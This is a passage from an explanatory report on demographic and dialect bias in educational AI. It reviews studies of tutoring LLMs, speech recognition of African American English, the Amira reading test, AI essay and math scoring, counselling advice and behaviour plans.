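No one has tested these explanations directly. An easy first step would be to run the readability formulas on the conversations Zhao's team already collected. If the tutors used simpler words with low-income students in those conversations too, the choice of measure would explain much of the disagreement.

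## What happens when a child does not write or speak standard English?

A child who uses a dialect may get less accurate answers from tutoring AI, though the evidence for this comes mostly from test questions that software converted into dialect. The child may also lose credit for words they read aloud correctly. That evidence comes mostly from adults, and the few studies of children's speech have found a much smaller gap.

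Dialect differs from the labels in most audits because it is part of the child's own language. A teacher can leave a pupil's race out of a prompt, but a pupil who writes in African American English (AAE) can't easily hide their dialect.

### Three rules of AAE

AAE has its own grammar, so a sentence can be wrong in AAE too.

Speakers of African American English (AAE) can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain that this happens only in the present tense and only where standard English allows a contraction. AAE speakers can say "She happy" because standard English allows "She's happy". They keep the "is" in "I know who she is" because standard English doesn't allow "I know who she's".

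The word "be" can mark a habit. "He be working" means that he works regularly, while "He working" means that he is working now. A tutor that treats "He be working" as a failed attempt at "He is working" gets the meaning wrong as well as the grammar.

A sentence can also mark a single negative more than once, so "I ain't doing no dishes" means "I'm not doing any dishes". Linguists call this negative concord. Spanish has a similar rule, and "No veo nada" is literally "I don't see nothing".

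### The same question in AAE and standard English

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in standard English and in African American English (AAE). The questions were 1,333 logic problems and 2,850 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. An LLM wrote the AAE versions from instructions covering 11 features of AAE grammar. AAE speakers rated a sample of its sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism.

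All seven models did worse in AAE on every kind of question:

| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Average drop across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic problems | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

Converting the questions into AAE may itself have caused some of this loss. When the researchers converted them back into standard English, 93.7% had the same meaning as the originals. Some of the others may have lost information that a model needed to answer them.

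The models were also less consistent in AAE. The researchers asked 100 of the questions ten times each, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied more between attempts when the question was in AAE. Its average accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that all seven models' explanations were easier to read when the question was in AAE than when it was in standard English. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores for easier text, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 48.5 for AAE questions and 40.5 for standard English ones. Explanations for AAE questions also had more pronouns and more positive and social words, and they sounded less certain.

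This resembles the warmer feedback that the Stanford researchers found for essays labelled as the work of Black students, although this prompt contained no label. But an explanation usually repeats some of the question's wording. If the AAE questions had shorter sentences or simpler words, the explanations would score as easier even if their reasoning was the same.

### Six varieties of English

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They converted questions into six varieties of English with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules from a linguistic database. The answer options stayed in standard English. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models they tested:

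| Variety | Questions from Google users | Science exam questions | Questions on 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| African American | 85.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| Southern | 85.8% | 97.2% | 69.8% |
| Appalachian | 85.7% | 97.2% | 68.7% |
| Chicano | 87.2% | 97.6% | 65.4% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.8% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% |

The low figure for Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak, is misleading. It covers only the 6,772 questions that the program changed, out of a set on 57 subjects, while the standard English figure covers 11,672. The changed questions may simply have been harder.

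The science exam questions are the closest to schoolwork. On those, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points when they were in African American English, or about one extra wrong answer in every 140 questions.

Pan and colleagues' headline figure is much larger, a loss of accuracy of up to about 20%. To get it, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This exaggerates the effect of dialect, because on those questions the model can lose correct answers but can't gain any. By this count, the small model Gemma 2B lost 15.6% of its correct answers on the 57 subjects when the questions were in AAE. Yet its overall accuracy was 34.2% in AAE and 34.1% in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. A weak model often guesses, and any rewording of a question can change a correct guess to a wrong one.

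The researchers also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three of them did a lot of damage on their own:

- "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a dog in the yard"
- no "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "She a doctor"
- "y'all" in place of "you"

In African American, Appalachian and Southern English, just one of these rules accounted for 64% to 85% of the total loss in accuracy on the questions where it applied. That suggests a child who uses only a little dialect could still get worse answers. But this analysis also used only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so some of the loss may come from models guessing right the first time and wrong the second. Dialect probably accounts for part of the loss, since other changes, such as dropping "the", rarely reduced accuracy.

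The two studies used different models and different ways of producing AAE, and either difference could explain why Zhou's team found losses several times as large. The program's version of AAE may be too mild, since Pan and colleagues cite research in which questions written by AAE speakers reduced accuracy more than the program's versions did. Neither study used questions written by children, whose spelling mistakes could make the problem worse. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may lose less accuracy.

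### Silent correction

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes its AAE from 17,479 Twitter posts by accounts that earlier researchers had identified as probably African American. An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote a standard English version of each post.

The researchers split each post in two, gave six open models the beginning and tested which ending each model preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

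On average, all six models gave the standard endings a higher probability even when the post had begun in AAE. This preference was strongest in sentences with negative concord. The models differed more when the researchers asked them to choose an ending. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often.

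The title claims more than this experiment can show. The researchers measured a preference between two endings and did not ask the models to edit anyone's writing. People wrote the AAE endings, while an LLM wrote the standard ones. LLMs often predict text by other LLMs more easily than people's casual posts, so part of the preference may have nothing to do with dialect.

If the preference does carry over to editing, a chatbot that a child asks to continue or tidy up a story might change a character's "Ain't nobody home" to "Nobody is home". In a formal essay, the pupil may want that change. But if the tool doesn't point it out, the pupil can't reject it and won't learn how the two varieties differ. The researchers also cite a study in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

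Dialect also affected how the models judged a writer's mood. They labelled posts as positive, negative or neutral, and gave the AAE and standard versions of a post different labels in 15% to 53% of cases. The two worst models also often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same post, so they may just be unreliable. But even Gemma 3, the most consistent model, labelled the AAE and standard versions differently in about one case in seven. An AI tutor that checks a child's messages for frustration could also judge the same message differently depending on its dialect.

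### How a reading tutor scores a child's voice

Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026) describe how software scores a test of oral reading in *KIRA*, a paper on a system they built at the University of California, Berkeley:

1. The software rejects unusable recordings and finds the parts that contain speech.
2. A speech recognition model writes down the words.
3. A program lines up this transcript with the page and marks each printed word as correct, misread or missing.
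4. The program counts the correct words.

Researchers usually measure the second step by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) ÷ words the person said

Suppose the page says, "The water in the lake was cold." A girl who speaks African American English (AAE) reads every word correctly but pronounces the last one "col'". She drops a consonant from the group at the end of the word, which linguists call consonant cluster reduction. It is more common before another consonant, as in "col' day", than before a vowel, as in "cold air". Speakers of other varieties of English do it too, at different rates.

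Without its "d", "cold" sounds the same as "coal", so the software writes "The water in the lake was coal." It gets one word in seven wrong, an error rate of about 14%. The program then compares "coal" with the page and marks "cold" as misread, so the girl gets six out of seven for a perfect reading. If this happens three times while she reads 60 words in a minute, her score is 57 words correct per minute. The tutor may then make her practise words she can already read, or keep her on easier passages.

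A tutor that checks individual sounds can be even stricter. Dong and colleagues' system includes a separate test in which children read single words. The test accepts only one pronunciation for 165 of its 170 words, so a child who drops a final consonant could get a note about a missing sound.

Dong and colleagues trained the system further on recordings of children, which reduced its word error rate on children's speech from 13.9% to 8.8%. Its error rate for individual sounds fell from 41.7% to 23.0%, still nearly one in four. The researchers have not tested it in classrooms, and their paper gives no results by race or dialect.

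### Speech recognition and Black adults

The best-known evidence of racial bias in speech recognition is a 2020 study, described by Mojarad and Tang, in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched pieces of speech. The error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the main problem was how the systems processed pronunciation.

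Companies have since replaced those systems, but the problem has not clearly gone away. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. In *Tackling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Southwell and Ward report that a popular tool was 24% less accurate for Black tutors than for White ones. Their project uses this tool to give tutors automatic feedback.

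Mojarad and Tang's experiment, from November 2026, separates the effects of sound and grammar. They ran 10,036 stretches of speech through five speech recognition systems. The speech came from interviews with 223 African American speakers, recorded between 1966 and 2019. The researchers compared the systems' results for speech with and without two features of African American English (AAE), one of sound (consonant cluster reduction) and one of grammar (a missing "is" or "are").

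The grammatical feature, a missing "is" or "are", raised the word error rate across the whole transcript by 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the system. Consonant cluster reduction raised it much less, by 3.2 points at most, and in most systems this effect disappeared in stricter analyses.

But consonant cluster reduction did affect how the word in which it occurred was transcribed. In the worst-affected system, the odds of a correct transcription were 2.16 times as high for a fully pronounced word as for a reduced one. If that system got "col'" right half the time, it would get "cold" right about 68% of the time. If Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, also got "col'" right half the time, it would get "cold" right about 55% of the time.

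When speech had both features, their effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer mistakes overall, but the two features did not consistently affect them less.

Which feature matters more depends on the kind of tutor. A child talking freely to a voice chatbot may well say "She happy", and the chatbot may then respond to a garbled version of it. A child reading aloud sees the "is" on the page, so the main danger is losing credit for words like "cold". The child might still read "She is happy" as "She happy", and a strict program would mark a missed word even though the child may have understood the sentence.

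The experiment probably underestimates the effect of consonant cluster reduction. Software labeled whether a speaker had dropped the consonant, and its labels matched one human listener's 64% of the time and another's 41% of the time. The two listeners agreed with each other 60% of the time. Sorting words into the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are. The experiment used the smallest English version of Whisper, and many products probably use better speech recognition.

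### What happens with children's speech?

Speech recognition is less accurate for children in general than for adults. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that most of those comparing age groups found the lowest accuracy for children and the highest for adults. Southwell and Ward found that models trained on adults had a word error rate of 8% for adults but up to 56% for ninth-graders. Models trained on younger children had an error rate of about 9% for that age group and 46% for the ninth-graders. A system that works well for one age group may therefore fail with another. Southwell and Ward's project also records in noisy classrooms, which may explain some of the difference.

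The best data on children's dialect come from Atlanta. For *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities*, Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 184 pupils in grades 3 to 8 who listened to a story and retold it. These are the word error rates for Whisper's large version:

| Group | Children | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 116 | 26.8% |
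| Speakers of other dialects | 68 | 25.4% |
| Reading below grade level | 142 | 27.0% |
| Reading at or above grade level | 32 | 21.1% |
| No reading or language disorder | 32 | 21.1% |
| Reading disorder and language impairment | 27 | 34.5% |

The dialect gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. The gap was 5.9 points between weak and strong readers, and 13.4 points between children with both disorders and children with neither. These larger gaps are also a serious problem, because weak readers are the children most likely to get a reading tutor.

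Many children in the comparison group spoke with features of Southern American English. Whisper may also have trouble with those features, which would help explain the small dialect gap. The well-known 2020 study compared AAE speakers from the eastern United States with speakers of general American English from California, so some of its gap may have come from regional differences. The small gap in Atlanta doesn't show that Whisper works well for Black children, because Whisper got about one word in four wrong for both groups.

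Small differences in transcripts can still affect scores. Johnson and colleagues compared human experts' scores with those of a simple program that gave credit for keywords from the story. The program was about 88% accurate for both groups when it used transcripts typed by people. With Whisper's transcripts, its accuracy was 84.4% for AAE speakers and 89.7% for the others. The drop for AAE speakers amounts to about four children, so it is only a hint of a problem.

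*An Analysis of Large Language Models for African American English*, by Johnson, Chance and colleagues (2023), looks at what the software did to the children's grammar. The researchers studied 191 children aged 8 to 13, also from Atlanta and probably including many of the same pupils. 101 of them sometimes used a verb without the ending standard English needs, as in "He didn't know what he want to buy". Whisper nearly always changed such verbs to the standard form, in this case "wants". It also nearly always wrote "nothing" when a child said "nothin".

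This is much more direct evidence of silent correction than the Twitter experiment, because the software rewrote what children said. Such correction can help a child, as when a tutor writes "nothing" for "nothin" and gives credit for a word read correctly. But it misleads a teacher who uses the transcript to see which verb forms a pupil uses. It could also hide reading mistakes, if the software writes the word it predicts instead of the one the child said.

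Both Atlanta studies used recordings of children telling stories. A reading tutor has the advantage of a text that shows which words should come next, so its errors may be quite different.

### Amira's evidence

Amira is an AI reading tutor and test that listens to children read aloud. Its maker, Amira Learning, calls it the most widely used system of its kind in the United States. MeriTalk SLG's *Santa Fe Schools Pause State Required Amira Reading Software Over Privacy Concerns* reports that New Mexico required all pupils from kindergarten to second grade to take the Amira test three times a year, starting in the 2025–26 school year.

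The most detailed evidence on whether Amira is fair comes from its vendor, Amira Learning. The company's *Delivering Equity* (2026) argues that Amira avoids the usual problem with dialect because, instead of transcribing speech, it checks whether the child has read each word on the page correctly. The company says it trained Amira on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech, half of it from schools where over 75% of pupils were students of colour. The people who marked reading errors in the training data were told to ignore consistent features of an accent or dialect.

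This design is sensible because a program that expects "cold" is less likely to transcribe the child's word as "coal". But a reading tutor must also detect when a child misreads "cold" as "coal", and in AAE the two can sound identical. The company accepts that Amira may count a dialect feature against a child when it is "indistinguishable from a reading error".

The company compared Amira's judgements with those of human experts, word by word. The judgements matched on 95.6% of words for African American students, 95.1% for English language learners (ELLs), 95.0% for other US students and 94.2% for students outside the United States. If the figures are right, they are good evidence against a large racial gap in overall accuracy.

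Results for African American students as a group are weaker evidence about dialect, because many of these students speak standard English, at least when they read aloud. Florida State University's *Speech Recognition in Education* similarly argues that adding more Black speakers to the training data is not enough unless the models also learn the patterns of dialects such as African American English.

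Overall agreement can also hide the error that matters most here. If children read 95 words in 100 correctly, a program that marked every word as correct would agree with the experts 95% of the time. To tell whether Amira penalises dialect, a school would need to know how often it marks correctly read words as wrong for speakers of each dialect. The company does not give this figure.

Another of its statistics, the correlation between Amira's and the experts' counts of words correct per minute, has a similar weakness. The correlation was at least 0.99 within every group, where the maximum is 1, but it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If Amira took five words off every African American child's score, the correlation for that group would not change.

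The company also checked whether individual test questions were harder for Black or Hispanic pupils than for White pupils with the same reading ability. It found this for at most 5% of questions in each grade. But the check could miss a penalty that affected all the spoken questions equally if the estimate of ability comes from the same test, because the penalty would lower that estimate too.

#### Children who speak another language at home

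In spring 2026, the company compared Amira with human scorers on 1,827 readings in seven Texas schools. Amira and the scorers agreed on 97.2% of words for children whose first language was English and 95.8% for other children. They therefore disagreed 50% more often for the second group, on 4.2 words per 100 rather than 2.8. The company dismisses this difference as noise but gives no margin of error.

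The company also points to New Mexico, where schools previously used a test that did not score children's voices. It found that ELLs did better relative to other pupils after the switch to Amira, and that the gap narrowed in every grade. That depends on how you measure the gap. In kindergarten, the share of pupils who reached proficiency changed like this:

| | Previous test | Amira |
|---|---|---|
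| ELLs | 10.4% | 16.7% |
| Other pupils | 31.4% | 40.3% |
| Gap | 21.0 points | 23.6 points |

The ELLs' proficiency rate went from 33% of the other pupils' rate to 41%, but the gap in percentage points widened. In the other grades, the gap narrowed on both measures. But the two tests had different questions and may have set different standards for proficiency, so neither result isolates the effect of scoring children's voices. The company itself says the comparison does not prove that the scoring is free of bias.

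#### Independent evidence

No independent researchers appear to have published a test of how accurately Amira scores children who speak AAE. The company cites favourable reviews by several states, including one for Georgia that ranked Amira first among the reading tests it considered, but says these reviews examined the same kinds of evidence as its white paper. Dong and colleagues write that commercial reading systems, including Amira, have not disclosed how their speech recognition works or how it performs on standard tests. They warn that this makes independent evaluation harder and could lead schools to misidentify which children are at risk.

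A convincing test would be simple to design. Researchers could record AAE speakers and other children reading the same passages, have experts who know the dialect mark the real reading errors, and compare how often Amira wrongly marked a word in each group. This would require recordings of children's voices, which have already caused controversy in New Mexico. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reports that the Santa Fe and Los Alamos districts declined to use Amira because of concerns about student privacy. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reports that 18 of the state's 89 districts and 100 charter schools had chosen other tests by September 2026. Thirty-five state lawmakers had also written to the education department with concerns about transparency and data safety.

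## Do AI scores, school advice and behaviour plans differ by group?

AI also writes about children when it produces marks, recommendations and plans for teachers or school records. The child may never read them, but they can determine which course or punishment the child gets. The evidence of bias in marks is mixed. Most gaps are small, and several studies found none. The evidence on school advice is stronger, and shows that models' advice reflects lower expectations of poor students when the models have little other information about them. The evidence on behaviour plans is one test with worrying results, which the two companies involved say they could not reproduce.

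### Score gaps and biased scores

Essay scores are biased if equally good essays get different scores depending on who wrote them. Suppose an AI scores essays from 1 to 6, and Black students average 3.0 while White students average 3.4. This score gap does not prove that the scores are biased, because the essays may differ in quality, for instance if the Black students went to schools with fewer resources.

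To tell the two apart, researchers need a second measure of quality, usually scores from trained human raters. If the raters gave these essays averages of 3.4 and 3.8, the AI is harsher but has not widened the gap. If they gave 3.4 and 3.6, the AI has doubled the gap. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* adds that an AI should also predict the human scores about equally well in every group. Otherwise it could give one group random scores with the right average.

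Comparing AI scores with human scores can only show whether the AI is more biased than the human raters. Raters who don't know a student's race can still see the student's dialect. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* describes earlier experiments in which people penalised African American English (AAE) grammar in an essay more than they penalised bad writing. GPT-4 was slightly less biased than they were. An AI that agrees perfectly with human raters may therefore have copied their bias, and one that disagrees may be fairer. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, which pools the results of earlier studies, recommends investigating both the AI and the human scoring when they disagree.

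### Essays by real students

Much of the evidence comes from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has a human score from 1 to 6, and most include details such as the writer's race and gender. The students are real, which is an advantage over most audits. But the researchers compare different essays, rather than the same essay with different student labels, so they have to separate bias from real differences between the essays.

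In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to imitate human essay scores and then had it score 10,356 other essays. Among students whose essays had received the same human score, the AI scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students, and girls 0.06 higher than boys. The human scores already had gaps in the same directions, so the AI slightly widened them. The differences for poorer students and English language learners (ELLs) were a little larger, at 0.10, but not statistically significant.

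Even these small differences may not be bias. Human scores are noisy, so two essays with the same score are not always equally good. The test-theory formula that pulls a score towards the group average applies here too. Suppose two groups' essays differ by 0.4 standard deviations on average, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.85, which is roughly what two raters would achieve if they agreed as well as PERSUADE's did. Among essays with the same human score, the expected difference in true quality is:

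(1 − 0.85) × 0.4 = 0.06 standard deviations

So an AI that judged every essay perfectly would still appear to widen the gap by about as much as XLNet did.

#### A penalty for Asian American students

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score essays without showing it any scored examples. The Hechinger Report, which saw a draft, reported results for 13,121 PERSUADE essays. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 compared with 4.3).

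This could happen without GPT-4o treating Asian American writers differently. The raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. If an AI lowered every human score of 3 or 4 by one point and every 5 or 6 by two, Asian American students would lose more on average, because they had the highest human scores in this collection. This would happen even though the AI gave the same score to all essays with the same human score.

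Which group has the largest penalty also depends on how researchers calculate it. A reader commented under the article that Black and Hispanic students had kept only 73% of their human scores, while Asian American students had kept 75%. Percentages are a poor measure, though, on a scale that starts at 1.

The extra penalty may also come from the prompt. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-4o, but gave it a sample essay for each score and told it what share of essays usually got that score. They used about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, another large collection of American students' writing. GPT-4o's average scores were close to human graders' averages for every group, with no significant difference for Asian and Pacific Islander students.

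*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) also gave its models examples. Seven of its eight models showed little difference in scoring errors between Asian and other writers, or between older and younger ones, although some showed gaps of up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. Each of these studies used different essays, so the examples may not be the only reason for the better results.

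#### A gap that human raters had already found

Burleigh and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored Black students substantially lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students (d = 0.71). Chalkbeat described what appears to be this result as AI replicating racial bias. The researchers were more cautious, because the human raters had also scored Black students lower. The gap may reflect unequal schooling, bias in the raters, or both, and the AI's scores can't show which.

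They were more concerned that GPT-4o gave too many essays a 3 or a 4 and none a 6. Scores this close together can make a scoring system look fairer than it is. An AI that gave every essay a 3 would show no gap between groups, but it would also deny a strong writer from an underserved group the mark that might get them into an advanced class.

### Mathematics answers

Mathematics should leave less room for bias, since an answer is usually right or wrong. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this with two samples of a student's work containing the same mathematics. One mentioned Whole Foods (an expensive supermarket), a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Four of the six answers in each sample were correct, so both deserved 67%. Eight models graded each sample 30 times:

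| Model | Change in score for the lower-income sample |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 point (not significant) |
| Five other models | 0 |

Five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed zero difference between the two samples because they gave both full marks every time, missing the two wrong answers. This ceiling effect could hide a bias, so the zeros are not evidence of fairness.

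The ten-point gap is also hard to interpret. Grading each sample 30 times makes it very unlikely that Gemini's gap was due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the gap would appear with other pieces of work. With a single pair of samples, any small difference between the two could have caused the gap. Quinceañeras suggest a Latino family as well as a lower income, so ethnicity may have played a part.

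The answers may also have differed mathematically. In the example in the paper's summary, the Whole Foods answer ends in "$23.03" and the Dollar General answer in "$23.0". This could be a misprint in the summary, but if the models were given the same text, a strict grader had a reason to mark the second answer wrong. Each answer is worth about 17 points, so a model that marked it wrong in 60% of its gradings would produce a gap of about ten points.

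#### African American English in mathematics answers

Siedahmed and colleagues used many more samples and found that changing a feature of AAE to standard English did not affect GPT-4o's scores. They collected 394 answers from ASSISTments, an online learning platform, in which students used such a feature while explaining their mathematical reasoning. They then made a copy of each answer with the feature changed, so that "because you is adding 200", for example, became "because you are adding 200". Changes to the prompt did affect the scores.

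This result is useful because real students wrote the answers and small penalties would add up. On the platform's scale of 0 to 4, a student who lost 0.2 points per answer would lose five points out of 100 over 25 problems.

But the researchers changed only one dialect feature per answer and left any others in place, along with the spelling mistakes. One standard English version still read "Its N because you are talking bout answers." If GPT-4o lowered its score because of "bout" or the spelling, it would have done so for both versions. The researchers found that one more AAE feature made no difference, but they didn't test whether a child who writes mostly in AAE gets the same mark as one who doesn't.

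The school subject may also explain why AAE lowered scores in the earlier essay experiments but not here. Essay scoring guides usually give credit for language, so a model may deduct marks for unfamiliar grammar. The grammar of a mathematics explanation should not affect its score.

#### Scores from tutoring conversations

UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* compares AI scores with standardised test scores instead of human ratings. UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free online tutoring, gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus the transcripts of 66 sessions between students and human tutors, and asked them to estimate each student's score on the test. The test runs from 0 to 1,400, and the students had taken it within a week of the session.

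The difference between the estimated and real scores did not vary significantly by race, but the study was too small to rule out a serious bias. The significance test for GPT-4 Turbo seems to have covered only 46 sessions in five racial groups, or about nine per group. On UPchieve's measure, Hispanic and Latino students came out on average about 7% lower than White students, and students who were both Black and Hispanic or Latino about 15% lower. With so few students, chance could produce differences like these, or hide larger ones.

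When UPchieve's staff read the models' explanations for their scores, they noticed that the models tended to treat students' statements that they were bad at mathematics as true, whether or not they were. This could put modest students at a disadvantage. UPchieve suggests that it might affect groups whose culture encourages modesty, but did not test that idea. Girls could also be at a disadvantage if they express less confidence than boys with the same ability.

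### Advice from an AI school counsellor

School advice often involves guessing at a child's future, which gives stereotypes more influence than they have when a model marks a piece of work. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) told six models to act as experienced school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about invented students. The models included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are much newer than those in the scoring studies.

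The researchers wrote 900 case descriptions for ten kinds of decision, including course placement, gifted programmes and discipline. Each description had 15 versions. One referred only to "a student", and the others added one of 14 labels for race and gender, income, or immigrant background. With three questions per description and six models, this produced 243,000 answers, each scored from 1 to 4. On the question about college, for example, 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university. The researchers measured bias like this:

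bias = average score with the label − average score for "a student"

Income had the largest and most consistent effects. These are the results when the description contained nothing about the student except the label:

| Decision | Low-income | Affluent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for after graduation | −0.59 | +0.39 | 0.98 |
| College advice | −0.42 | +0.47 | 0.89 |

The models therefore placed affluent students almost one step higher on a four-step scale. Working-class students got results similar to those of low-income students.

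The effects of race were less consistent and often favoured minorities. Asian girls scored 0.36 higher than "a student" for college advice, and Black girls scored 0.37 higher. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 lower for gifted programmes and 0.36 lower for extracurricular activities. Most comparisons showed no detectable bias. In the six kinds of decision that the researchers analysed as a whole, 111 of 756 comparisons (14.7%) were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

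#### How much the model knows about the student

The gaps shrank when the models received facts about the student. For the income labels, the average size of the bias, regardless of sign, fell from 0.31 with no other information to 0.08 when the description gave average grades and attendance. Across all the labels, it was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. Some of the remaining 0.07 may be noise, since random differences don't cancel out when signs are ignored.

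This roughly matches the formula for estimated ability. When there is no score, the reliability r is 0 and the best estimate is the group average. The models also had to choose one of four answers and could not reply that they needed more information. So the largest gaps occur where a careful counsellor would refuse to answer.

That doesn't excuse the gaps in advice. Several questions asked for a prediction, such as how likely the student was to succeed, and a lower prediction for poor students might be accurate on average. But others asked what the counsellor would recommend. Poor students may go to university less often because they can't afford it or because nobody encouraged them, and neither is a reason to recommend university to fewer of them.

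Giving the models more information did not always reduce the bias. When the description praised a student in vague terms, the models were more likely to attribute an immigrant student's results to a lack of effort than those of someone described only as "a student" (a bias of −0.25). When it gave average grades and attendance instead, they were more likely to attribute the immigrant student's results to outside circumstances (+0.30).

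When the description criticised the student in vague terms, such as "inconsistent" or "disengaged", the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than "a student". For gifted programmes, Black boys scored 0.56 higher. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have led the models to over-correct for some groups. Because adding almost any label raised the score, "a student" is an imperfect baseline. Comparing low-income students directly with affluent ones, as in the last column of the table, avoids this problem.

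The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 had the smallest biases, and only its bias against working-class students was statistically significant. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest income gaps. DeepSeek Reasoner still had an average bias of +0.29 when given average grades and attendance, but it also rated White students more favourably, so much of this bias was a difference between labelled and unlabelled students.

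All the students were invented, and no real counsellor saw the advice. Counsellors normally have a student's grades and attendance, so the smaller gaps probably better reflect careful use. The larger gaps are more relevant when a teacher types one sentence about a child and asks what to do.

### Behaviour plans

In its 2025 audit of MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, the non-profit Common Sense Media asked for behaviour plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, changing only the student's name. According to Chalkbeat, Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". Kareem's plan was to "clearly define expectations and teach replacement behaviors", and it didn't mention positive reinforcement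 or how to respond to aggression.

Chalkbeat describes the plans for students with Black-coded names as more punitive. These three examples only partly support that, because an immediate response can still be calm and Lakeesha's plan also includes positive reinforcement. The clearest difference is that Kareem's plan gives a teacher much less guidance. Three plans also can't show what was typical of the whole set. To find that out, people who did not know the names would need to rate every plan for how punitive and how specific it was.

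The companies said they could not reproduce the result, but their statements include no figures or description of how they tested. Prothero (2025) reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* that Google nevertheless switched off the Google Classroom shortcut for suggesting behaviour strategies while it investigated. MagicSchool, whose website called its assistant "an unbiased tool", pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter students' names. Leaving out names removes the cue that Common Sense Media tested, but a description of the child's behaviour or family could still contain other cues.

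Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans, progress reports or individualized education programs (IEPs), which set out the support a disabled student will get. Its reason is that these documents should draw on many sources over a long period, while the AI has only what the teacher typed. The counselling audit suggests that bias is also largest when a model has so little information.

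Five months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the school version of Gemini would still draft IEPs and notices removing a student from school. The assessment did not test whether those drafts changed with the student's name.

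## Why do language models treat learners differently?

Bias can enter a tutoring AI through the text that trains its language model, the human preferences that developers use to tune it, the model's inferences from a child's writing, and the profile and instructions that the product adds. The evidence is strongest for the last of these, because matched audits show that a label in the prompt changes the reply. For the other three, researchers have found biased data and biased models but have seldom shown that the data caused the models' bias.

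Suppose a fifth-grader called Tiana writes to a science tutor, "The plant died cause it ain't get no light." Her explanation is right, and her grammar follows the rules of African American English (AAE). The tutor replies, "Great job! The plant died because it didn't get any light. Plants use light to make food." The tutor praises her, changes her English without comment and gives her the next idea instead of asking what the plant needs light for. Each of the four stages could have contributed to this reply.

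### Training text

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, an LLM learns which words tend to occur together, including words for groups of people and words for ability. Researchers can measure such associations in a text with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = ln(how often two words occur together ÷ how often they would by chance)

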